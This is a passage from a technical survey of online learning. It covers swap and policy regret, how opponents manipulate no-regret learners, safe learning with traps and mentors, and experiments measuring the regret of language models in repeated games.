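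$$\text{opponent's payoff per round} \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + C\cdot\frac{\text{swap regret}}{T}.$$

In the Up/Down game, $C$ is 2, because Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if the opponent plays Up with probability at least $(1-\rho)/2$, and the opponent then earns at most $2\rho$. The learner in the table had swap regret of 0.45 per round, so by the formula the opponent could earn at most 0.9, which is exactly what it earned.

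Blum and Mansour's algorithm would do much better here. When the learner moves to Right after the opponent changes plan, the copy responsible for Right repeatedly faces Down and soon recommends Mid. After 10,000 rounds, the general bound on this algorithm's swap regret limits the opponent to about 0.15 per round.

But the constant $C$ can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, when it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are zero. The Stackelberg value is zero, because Right is the learner's best response if the opponent plays Up with any positive probability. But if the opponent plays Up half the time, a learner that always plays Left has regret of only 0.005 per round, while the opponent earns 0.5 per round. Here $C$ is 100. If the learner has tuned its algorithm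 for payoffs between 0 and 1, the general bound limits the opponent to 0.1 per round only after about 5.5 million rounds.

### When external regret is enough

A learner with only two actions needs no special algorithm to keep its swap regret low. Besides leaving its actions unchanged, it can swap them in three ways: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. Always playing the second changes only the rounds in which it played the first, and vice versa. The gain from exchanging them is therefore the sum of the gains from the two constant choices, so swap regret is at most twice external regret. For the umbrella carrier who trusted Laplace's rule, it was exactly twice. The Up/Down game gives the learner three actions because, with only two, low external regret would guarantee low swap regret.

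Small external regret is also enough in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A learner with small regret earns nearly as much as the best fixed reply to the opponent's overall mix of actions, so the opponent earns little more than it could guarantee itself against any player. The Up/Down game is not zero-sum. When the opponent plays Down and the learner plays Right, the opponent gains 2 and the learner loses nothing, so the learner can't tell from its total payoff that it is being exploited.

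### Every rule with large swap regret is manipulable

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. Suppose a learner has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, where $r_t(j)$ is the payoff of action $j$ in round $t$ and $\sigma$ is the best swap in hindsight. They construct a game in which the opponent has one action for each round of that sequence. If the opponent plays action $t$ and the learner plays $j$, their payoffs are

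$$u_L(t,j) = r_t(j), \qquad u_O(t,j) = \tfrac12\bigl(r_t(\sigma(j)) - r_t(j)\bigr).$$

When the opponent plays its actions in order, the learner observes the original sequence and makes the same choices as before. The opponent's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would have gained from the swap, so its payoffs total $R/2$.

If $j$ is the learner's best response to a fixed mix of the opponent's actions, then $\sigma(j)$ cannot give the learner a higher payoff than $j$ does, so the opponent's average payoff is at most zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most zero, and the opponent beats it by at least $R/2$. Mansour and colleagues then reduce the number of opponent actions to $2^N$, where $N$ is the number of learner actions, so that the game does not grow with $T$. If the learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so can the opponent's profit.

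For the learner in the 1,000-round table, the best swap replaces Right with Mid. The construction then gives the opponent −1/2 when the learner plays Right against Up, and +1/2 when it plays Right against Down. The Up/Down game has the same pattern, but its payoffs are four times as large and it also penalizes the opponent whenever the learner plays Mid.

The converse guarantees that the rule can be exploited in some game, but the learner may never play that game. A developer who knows the payoffs in advance could check whether an ordinary no-regret rule is safe with those payoffs, but a developer who releases a general-purpose learner cannot, because they don't know which payoffs it will face.

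### The parallel with Dutch strategies

A Dutch strategy also exploits a known rule in stages. In the barometer example, the bookie sells the agent a bet because he knows the agent's rule will later let him buy it back for less. In the Up/Down game, the opponent spends 500 rounds raising Left's total and lowering Mid's because it knows how the learner will use those totals later. In each case, a theorem and its converse identify the safe rules. A deterministic rule for updating credences is safe from Dutch strategies exactly when it conditionalizes, and a learning rule is safe from manipulation exactly when its swap regret grows more slowly than $T$.

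An opponent who knows the learning rule can still exploit a learner that is safe from Dutch books. Suppose a Bayesian learner uses Laplace's rule to forecast whether the opponent will play Up, and plays the action with the highest expected payoff. No bookie could make a Dutch book against its credences, but it behaves almost exactly like the learner in the table, and the opponent earns about 880 over the same 1,000 rounds.

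Calibration protects a learner who best-responds to a Foster–Vohra forecaster's predictions, because such a learner has small swap regret. The opponent therefore cannot keep profiting from the learner's outdated expectations.

Unlike a Dutch book, which always costs the agent money, manipulation can leave the learner no worse off than Stackelberg play would. In the Up/Down game, the learner finishes with 0 whether the opponent manipulates it or repeats the best fixed mix. The manipulated learner does lose the chance to earn 450 from the opponent's change of plan.

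### Finding a profitable plan

Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's problem as one of steering. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends on the differences between its actions' total payoffs, which one can picture as a point on a map with a region for each action. Each of the opponent's actions pushes the point in a particular direction. The opponent looks for a route that keeps the point in regions where its own actions earn high payoffs, even if the point must first cross less profitable regions.

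Finding the opponent's best plan is hard in general. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that no polynomial-time program can always find a near-optimal plan against exponential weights, unless P = NP. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and to opponents that may mix their actions in every round. Their proof encodes a hard graph problem in a game where the opponent must first activate some of the learner's choices and then collect a reward from them. In zero-sum games, however, an opponent can come within the learner's regret bound of the best possible plan by playing a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

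These hardness results offer a learner limited protection, because they concern finding the best possible plan in the hardest games. An opponent needs only a plan that beats $V$, and in the Up/Down game such a plan is simple enough to describe in one sentence.

An opponent may also have to discover the learner's payoffs during the game. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) describe games in which finding even the Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the same games, an opponent can find it in polynomially many rounds against any learner with no swap regret. The mean-based learner takes longer because old payoffs delay its response to anything the opponent tries.

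An opponent with a copy of the learner can avoid much of this difficulty. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, prove that in a large set of games, an opponent with a sufficiently accurate simulator can find a nearly optimal fixed strategy in polynomially many interactions, counting those with the simulator. Publishing a learner's code gives opponents such a simulator.

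### What the Stackelberg value is worth to the learner

The theorem limits what the opponent can gain but guarantees the learner little. Suppose a seller sets a price each day for an item that is worth \$3 to a buyer. The seller's best commitment is a price of about \$2.99, because a buyer who best-responds will still accept it. A buyer with no swap regret therefore pays almost the full value every day, even though nobody has manipulated it. The buyer might get a lower price by refusing to buy for a while, but swap regret takes the seller's prices as given, so it doesn't account for this possibility as policy regret does.

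A learner can benefit from being manipulable. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) cite earlier work on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable no-regret rule. They therefore ask which rules a learner should avoid if it knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. One rule dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much per round whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and substantially more for some opponent payoffs.

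They compare rules by their "menus", the sets of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent can bring about against each rule. The menu of a mean-based learner in the Up/Down game includes 50% Up and Left, 5% Down and Left, and 45% Down and Right. That combination is not on the menu of any learner with no swap regret, because such a learner would replace Right with Mid.

All rules with no swap regret have the same menu, so in the long run it makes no difference to an opponent which of them it faces. No other rule dominates them. But in large classes of games, some other rule dominates exponential weights and many related algorithms. That is a good argument against using these popular algorithms with a strategic opponent, but it doesn't identify a single best replacement, because there are infinitely many undominated rules.

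A learner may also have reason to abandon such a rule when its opponent uses one too. Brown and colleagues consider games with no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no pair of non-randomized actions are best responses to each other. In almost all of these games, if both players use rules with no swap regret, at least one could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

### Private information

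Small swap regret is no longer enough to protect a learner from exploitation when the learner has information that the opponent lacks. Suppose an item is worth \$2 to a buyer on half of all days and \$3 on the others, and only the buyer knows which days are which. The seller's best fixed price is \$2, which leaves the buyer with an average gain of 50 cents a day. Braverman and colleagues showed that if the buyer is mean-based, a seller who changes the auction over time can take almost the entire average value of \$2.50.

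Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each kind of day does not always protect the buyer. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which an opponent still gets more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner.

A swap is hard to define here because the learner now chooses a plan that assigns an action to each kind of day. A learner that bids high half the time on both kinds could be mixing "always high" with "always low", or "high only on \$3 days" with "high only on \$2 days". Both mixtures produce the same daily behaviour, but a rule that swaps one plan for another would change them differently.

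In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve this with profile swap regret. They take the average record of both players' strategies and consider every way of splitting it into pairs of one learner strategy and one opponent strategy. For each split, they calculate how much the learner would gain by best-responding to the opponent's strategy in every pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest of these gains.

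A rule is safe from manipulation in these games exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. The result also covers games such as poker, in which players make several moves in turn. Computing profile swap regret from a given record of play is NP-hard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps it to order $\sqrt T$. In a game of dimension $d$, an opponent facing this algorithm can beat its own Stackelberg value by at most order $\sqrt{dT}$ in total.

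### Several learners at once

An opponent may also face several learners, as the owner of an online marketplace does when many sellers use pricing algorithms. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an opponent can manipulate the learners jointly even if each has no swap regret.

In their example, an opponent and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the learners choose differently. Both learners run Blum and Mansour's algorithm and see the same history, so they play 1 with the same probability $p$. They choose independently given $p$, so they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 1/2.

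If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, neither action gets ahead, $p$ stays close to 1/2, and the opponent earns almost 1/2 per round. No fixed mix earns as much. Even a fair coin typically produces about $\sqrt T$ more of one outcome than the other, and with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt T$, an imbalance of this size moves $p$ away from 1/2 by an amount that does not shrink in longer games.

Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about one hundred-thousandth per round, but it never disappears. They measure it relative to the best fixed mix played against the same learners, rather than the Stackelberg value, because several learners can respond to one mix in many different ways.

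They also give rules that prevent joint manipulation while keeping each learner's swap regret small. In every round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and play their strategies from it. The learners have their real payoffs in this game, but the opponent's payoffs measure how far the record of play has drifted from outcomes in which the learners play an equilibrium against a fixed mix. The average record approaches those outcomes at a rate of $\sqrt{2/T}$. The learners must know one another's payoffs. A modified version keeps each learner's swap regret small even if another learner stops following the rules.

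Computing a Nash equilibrium can be extremely slow, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general solution avoids this difficulty. They construct an opponent whose best available payoff in each round is the most that either of two learners could gain by changing its own action, so it profits whenever the learners are not in equilibrium. Any efficient learning rules that kept its profit small would also find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Learners that shared secret random numbers could act as a single player and avoid the problem, but competing sellers may not trust one another enough to share them, and regulators often restrict what sellers may share.

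## What is missed when actions shape later data or errors cannot be undone?

External regret treats outcomes as fixed regardless of what the learner does. This is reasonable for weather forecasting, because the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. But if a partner or customer responds to the learner's actions, other choices would have produced other outcomes, so a learner can have no regret and still do badly.

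### A partner who reciprocates

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the learner's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that defects in all 100 rounds earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 20.6. Its external regret is zero, because always cooperating against those same partner moves would have earned only 0.6. But if the learner had always cooperated, the partner would have too, and the learner would have earned 60.

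The cooperator has external regret of 20, because its partner cooperated 100 times and defecting against those moves would have earned 80 instead of 60. Defecting earns 0.2 more in each round whatever the partner does, so a learner's external regret is 0.2 times the number of rounds in which it cooperates. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round, and its average payoff against this partner falls to 0.2. Requiring small swap regret doesn't help, since a learner who always defects has no swap regret.

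### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret to fix this. Let $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ if the learner has played $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_{a}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a,\dots,a).$$

External regret instead uses $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$ in the second sum, which is the loss from switching to $a$ in round $t$ alone. Against tit-for-tat, a learner who always defects has a policy regret of 60 − 20.6 = 39.4, and a learner who always cooperates has none.

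Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action provokes the opponent into giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it loses almost every round. Its regret stays low because every alternative has the same loss in those rounds.

No learner can keep policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the adversary knows that the learner's most likely first action is $y$, with probability $p$. If the learner plays $y$ in the first round, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every loss is 0. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $p(T-1)$, while repeating any other action from the start would have lost nothing. With two actions, $p$ is at least 1/2, so policy regret is at least about 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. External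 regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

A guarantee becomes possible if the opponent's memory is limited, so that the loss depends only on the learner's current action and its previous $m$ actions. For both tit-for-tat and an ordinary penalty for switching actions, $m = 1$.

The learner can then take an algorithm such as EXP3 and slow it down. It plays each action EXP3 chooses for $\tau$ rounds in a row and reports only the average loss to EXP3, which treats the whole batch as one round. At most the first $m$ rounds of a batch still reflect what the learner did before it. If EXP3's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

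$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but give EXP3 fewer rounds to learn from. The best choice of $\tau$ gives a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for external regret. With two actions, a million rounds, $m = 1$ and batches of 100, the bound is about 26,750, or 0.027 per round.

Against tit-for-tat, a batch of 100 cooperations earns at least 0.594 per round, even if the previous batch was all defections, while a batch of defections earns at most 0.206. EXP3 therefore learns to cooperate, which makes its external regret grow by about 0.2 per round. In this game no learner can keep both kinds of regret small.

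### Opponents who respond to the whole history

An action can matter indefinitely even if the opponent looks back only a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It looks back just one round, but after a single defection it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next.

In June 2026, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues proposed a measure for such games, called repeated policy regret, in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. It holds the opponents' strategies fixed instead of their moves, and replays the whole game with a different strategy for the learner that may respond to the history and change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have small repeated policy regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to $T$.

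Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can keep this regret small unless the alternative strategy changes slowly enough and neither it nor the opponents have perfect memory. Even a rule that looks back only one round can break the guarantee, because a player can use its own moves to pass information from one round to the next. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially. If two histories share the same last $k$ rounds, the probabilities of any action after them may differ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{k+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1.

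This condition excludes exact tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating drops from one to zero after a defection. A version that sometimes makes a random move can satisfy it. But one of the paper's three algorithms needs $\gamma \le 1/8$ in a two-player game, so the opponent's behaviour can depend only slightly on past play. If the opponent cooperates half the time after one history, it can cooperate at most about 56% of the time after any other. That algorithm also bounds only a weaker form of regret, in which the learner deviates in one round at a time. Another algorithm handles more responsive opponents, provided they change their strategies slowly and always leave some probability for random moves. The third assumes a subroutine that can solve hard optimisation problems.

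Guarantees on external regret need no assumptions about the opponent. However, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent is adaptive. Small swap regret still protects a learner from manipulation by such an opponent, but neither measure captures whether the opponent would have treated the learner better if the learner had acted differently.

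### When one mistake is too many

Suppose a loss of 1 means a crash. With two actions, the bound for exponential weights allows up to 118 more crashes than the best fixed action over 10,000 rounds, and up to 1,177 more over a million rounds. The permitted rate of extra crashes falls from 1.2% to 0.12%, but the permitted number keeps rising. If the first crash destroys the vehicle, the learner never reaches the rounds in which its average would have improved.

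In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions earn rewards and also change the state of its environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to the length of the game. In the paper's example, action $a$ earns 1 per round, but taking action $b$ even once leads to a state that pays 0 forever. A second environment swaps the roles of $a$ and $b$. Before its first move, an agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so in at least one of the two it enters the trap on that move with probability at least 1/2. The adversary that punishes the learner's first action in every later round creates the same kind of trap.

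Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible errors. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others that the environment resets at regular intervals. A third approach compares the agent only with what it could still have earned after its earlier mistakes. An agent that falls into a trap in the first round has no further regret, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this third kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

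Her solution lets the agent delegate some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best long-run action in every state. It may otherwise be mediocre, so an agent that always delegated could do badly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If not, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. What the advisor does then helps the agent rule out hypotheses. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls very low, at a small risk of dropping the true one.

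Kosoy measures the length of the game by a horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is now the factor by which each round of delay reduces the value of a reward. Regret grows like $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $h^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring other factors. But those factors are large, and the worst-case regret bound is also multiplied by at least $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplier is at least 1,000, so the bound is not useful until the horizon is around a trillion rounds.

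### Asking a mentor

Requiring the learner's list of hypotheses to include the truth is a strong requirement in a complicated environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require this. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the probability of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

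Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. As the game gets longer, total regret must shrink to zero rather than just grow slowly, and so must the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks for help.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and similar inputs carry similar risks. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the learner choose in other sections. The wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks only 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will take the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11}$, or less than one in 50,000.

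The positive result needs two further restrictions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the learner knows, and the class must be simple enough for ordinary online learning. (If an adversary chooses the inputs exactly, it must have finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force. If the adversary can choose only a fairly spread-out distribution for each input, finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, is enough.) The learner must also be able to generalise locally. If the mentor's action for input $x'$ is $\pi(x')$, then

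$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is then nearly as safe as asking again.

The algorithm runs exponential weights over the possible mentor policies and queries the mentor in a few randomly chosen rounds to update the weights. This limits how often its action differs from the mentor's. It also queries the mentor whenever the input is far from every earlier input where it observed the mentor choose the proposed action, which limits the risk from each mistake.

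For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a million rounds in one dimension give a regret of 0.01 with 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, the regret is 0.52 with about 720,000 questions, so the learner would ask in most rounds and still have a weak guarantee.

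*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must earn rewards as well as stay safe. It compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the comparison therefore counts the reward it loses in every later round.

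The proof uses the earlier guarantee. Roughly, if the agent's mistakes add at most $r$ to the total probability of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor, they add at most $r$ to the regret per round, or $rT$ in total. Since $r$ shrinks to zero, regret grows more slowly than $T$. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring logarithms. Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states, but it guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor.

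Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can provide. An adversary who can make a dangerous input look like a familiar safe one violates the local generalisation assumption, and the learner won't ask for help.

When no mentor is available, the learner can abstain instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the learner acts only within a trusted region, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting would be harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than $T$, but this guarantee requires inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

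### What a prior can contribute

A Bayesian agent can consider a disaster before it happens. Suppose an untried action would gain 1 unit per round for 1,000 rounds but might cause a disaster that loses 10 million. An agent that gives the disaster a probability of one in 1,000 expects to lose 10,000 from it, which is more than the 1,000 it could gain, so it refuses. An agent that gives it a probability of one in 100,000 expects to lose only 100, so it goes ahead. Both agents are coherent, but either could have the probability wrong. The first may never find out because it doesn't try the action, and the second may find out only when the disaster happens.

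The prior matters in the same way when a partner responds to the learner. Suppose a Bayesian thinks its partner is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect. It can cooperate in the first round, see how the partner responds, and then choose the better reply. Over 100 rounds it earns at least 60 from tit-for-tat and gives up only 0.2 against a constant defector. But a Bayesian whose prior treats the partner's moves as independent of its own will always defect. Tit-for-tat responds with 99 defections, which fit that assumption well, so the learner never sees evidence that it would have earned more by cooperating.

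*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* belongs to a research programme that uses regret bounds to define what it means for an agent to learn its environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of the programme, starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, but it satisfies no regret bound across them, because they include pairs like the one with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Traps are especially common when the environment contains other agents, because they may remember what the agent has done.

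Bayesian regret is one way to connect the two approaches. It measures how much less reward an agent gets than someone who knew the true environment, averaged over the prior. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising expected reward. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret under some natural prior.

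Whether Bayesian regret vanishes depends partly on how one describes the uncertainty. If the two environments with $a$ and $b$ swapped are separate, equally likely hypotheses, even the best agent has a Bayesian regret of about $T/2$. If they are one environment in which a hidden coin toss decides which action is the trap, the best agent's Bayesian regret is zero. The agent behaves and earns the same in both cases. An agent with vanishing Bayesian regret can therefore still fall into traps, since under a description like the second, falling into one counts as bad luck.

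Bayesian decision theory gives an answer even when the agent has only one attempt and nobody to ask, a case in which no worst-case guarantee is possible. But the answer is only as good as the prior, and with traps even computing the best plan can be intractable. Supporters of regret bounds can fairly say that a learner with a safe mentor and reliable comparisons between inputs can avoid catastrophe without anyone estimating its probability. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* never observes the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies the assumptions.

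Some guarantees need only a partly correct prior. *Online Learning 3 Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* describes a learner that faces an adversarial stream of examples and chooses when to explore. Its regret and number of exploration steps grow more slowly than $T$ if its beliefs about the risk of catastrophe contain "some grain of truth".

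## How do language models score on these norms?

Developers do not usually train language models to satisfy any of these norms, but a language model can still play the repeated game. In each round, the experimenter puts the results so far into the prompt and asks for the next forecast or action. In most of the tests below, the model's weights never change, so any learning is in-context learning, meaning that the model's behaviour changes in response to the prompt.

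### Regret on short sequences

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models on repeated choices between two actions. In each round the model received the past losses of both actions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave a probability for playing each one. The researchers told it to do as well as possible overall but did not mention regret. Most games lasted 25 rounds.

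A finite experiment cannot show that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests instead. One counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If falls were no more likely than rises, 17 or more falls in 24 comparisons would happen less than 3.2% of the time. The other test fits a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round number, and a slope below 1 suggests sublinear growth.

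Both tests are easy to pass over 25 rounds. Suppose a learner's regret after $t$ rounds is $1 + 0.3t$, which grows linearly. Its regret per round is $0.3 + 1/t$, which falls every round, and the fitted slope is about 0.64. The learner therefore passes both tests, even though its regret per round never drops below 0.3.

GPT-4 did well by these tests on most of the sequences, which included random losses and losses that followed a straight line or a wave. It sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights. GPT-4o also passed on random losses over 500 rounds, when its prompt gave only each action's total loss so far. Its slopes were about 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for FTRL. When the models played repeated games against one another, their regret was also often lower than FTRL's.

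Park and colleagues then looked for harder sequences. In one, the better action alternates, which defeats Follow the Leader, but GPT-4 handled it easily because it recognised the pattern. On two other sequences, neither test could rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The first is a noisy version of the alternating sequence. In the second, an adaptive adversary sees the model's probabilities, then assigns a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other.

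Exponential weights has very low regret against this adversary because it keeps its probabilities close to 50% each. A model that puts 80% probability on one action in every round loses 8 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so the model's regret grows by at least 3 per round. The result suggests GPT-4 kept favouring one action too strongly.

Against an adversary, these failures matter more than the successes. Even if every loss were either 0 or 10, there would be $4^{25}$, or about a million billion, possible sequences of 25 rounds. Good average results on a few kinds of sequence show what to expect on similar data, but an adversary would choose a different kind.

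The models also had trouble when losses changed suddenly. In one experiment, the losses flipped three times in 25 rounds. Park and colleagues compared each model with the best action in every round, which is a stricter standard than external regret. With full information, GPT-4's regret was 30.0, compared with 36.5 for a version of FTRL that restarts periodically. When the models saw only the loss of the action they had played, GPT-4's regret was 35.9 with a slope of 0.95, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's slope was 1.01.

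Newer tests also use short games. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) measures the regret of DeepSeek-V3 against the best of several experts, over 100 rounds and 30 problem instances. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate the price of an item 20 times, and each copy could read the earlier negotiations. Under most of the 49 combinations of instructions they tried, the first player earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

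Such stagnation need not mean high regret, because two players who already respond well to each other have nothing to improve. But Liu and colleagues substantially improved the model's earnings over repeated play by having it predict the opponent's replies from past negotiations, draft several possible messages, simulate how the negotiation would continue after each, and send the most profitable one. The method imitates smooth fictitious play, which has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in simple matrix games, but that guarantee does not carry over to a language model's approximate version.

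### Training for low regret

Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a model trained only to predict text could have low regret. They consider training text that describes people who see noisy evidence about some fixed losses and then report the action that is truly best. They prove that, under assumptions about the noise, a model that accurately predicts such text behaves like follow-the-perturbed-leader. This algorithm adds random noise to each action's total loss and plays the action with the lowest result, and it has low regret even on adversarial sequences. When they fitted this account to GPT-4's choices, it predicted them well where GPT-4 had low regret but poorly where GPT-4 did not.

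Mohri, Sanford and Schneider (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study a model that predicts an opponent's next action and plays an approximate best response. They show that some distributions of training sequences lead to high regret. But if the model has access to the whole history, then for every distribution there is another that gives almost the same probability to every event and leads to low regret.

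The two can still make very different predictions after a history to which both assign extremely low probability, and an adversary's sequence is often such a history. A developer could therefore protect a model against adversaries while losing almost no accuracy on ordinary data. Mohri and colleagues show that the layers of a standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out the correction.

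A more direct approach is to train on regret itself. Park and colleagues designed a "regret loss" that samples many sequences, computes the model's regret on each, and can give most weight to those with the highest regret. It does not need examples of correct actions. Small Transformers trained this way had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 failed, although GPT-4 still did better in repeated games. These Transformers read only numbers, so the experiment does not show that the same training would fix GPT-4's failures.

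*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to models that reason in words. The model plays the same scenario several times, and the researchers fine-tune it on the runs with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning. They then repeat the process with the improved model. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, trained on games of 25 rounds and tested over 50 rounds with three actions. Each cell gives the average regret over the test runs, followed by the highest.

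| Rewards | FTRL | Gemma before training | Gemma after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 28.0 / 49.7 | 20.6 / 137.2 | 20.5 / 93.1 |
| Uniform | 38.9 / 55.0 | 28.5 / 227.5 | 12.1 / 122.5 |
| Wave-shaped trend | 12.3 / 54.3 | 18.0 / 186.8 | 13.3 / 139.8 |

Training lowered Gemma's highest regret in all three cases and clearly lowered its average regret in two. On uniform rewards, Gemma's average regret was less than a third of FTRL's, but its worst run had more than twice the regret of FTRL's worst. A regret bound concerns the worst case, so FTRL still does better by that standard. GPT-4o mini came closer to FTRL in the worst case. After training, its average regret over 25 rounds was below FTRL's for all three kinds of reward, and its highest regret was 53.3, 39.7 and 39.6, compared with 39.6, 39.2 and 38.1 for FTRL.

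The evidence is weaker when the model sees only the reward of the action it played. Over 100 rounds with this feedback, the highest regret of another small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 228 to 187 after training, but the difference in its final regrets before and after training was not statistically significant ($p = 0.28$). Choosing the runs with the lowest regret for training also rewards lucky guesses and does not directly train the model to avoid its worst outcomes.

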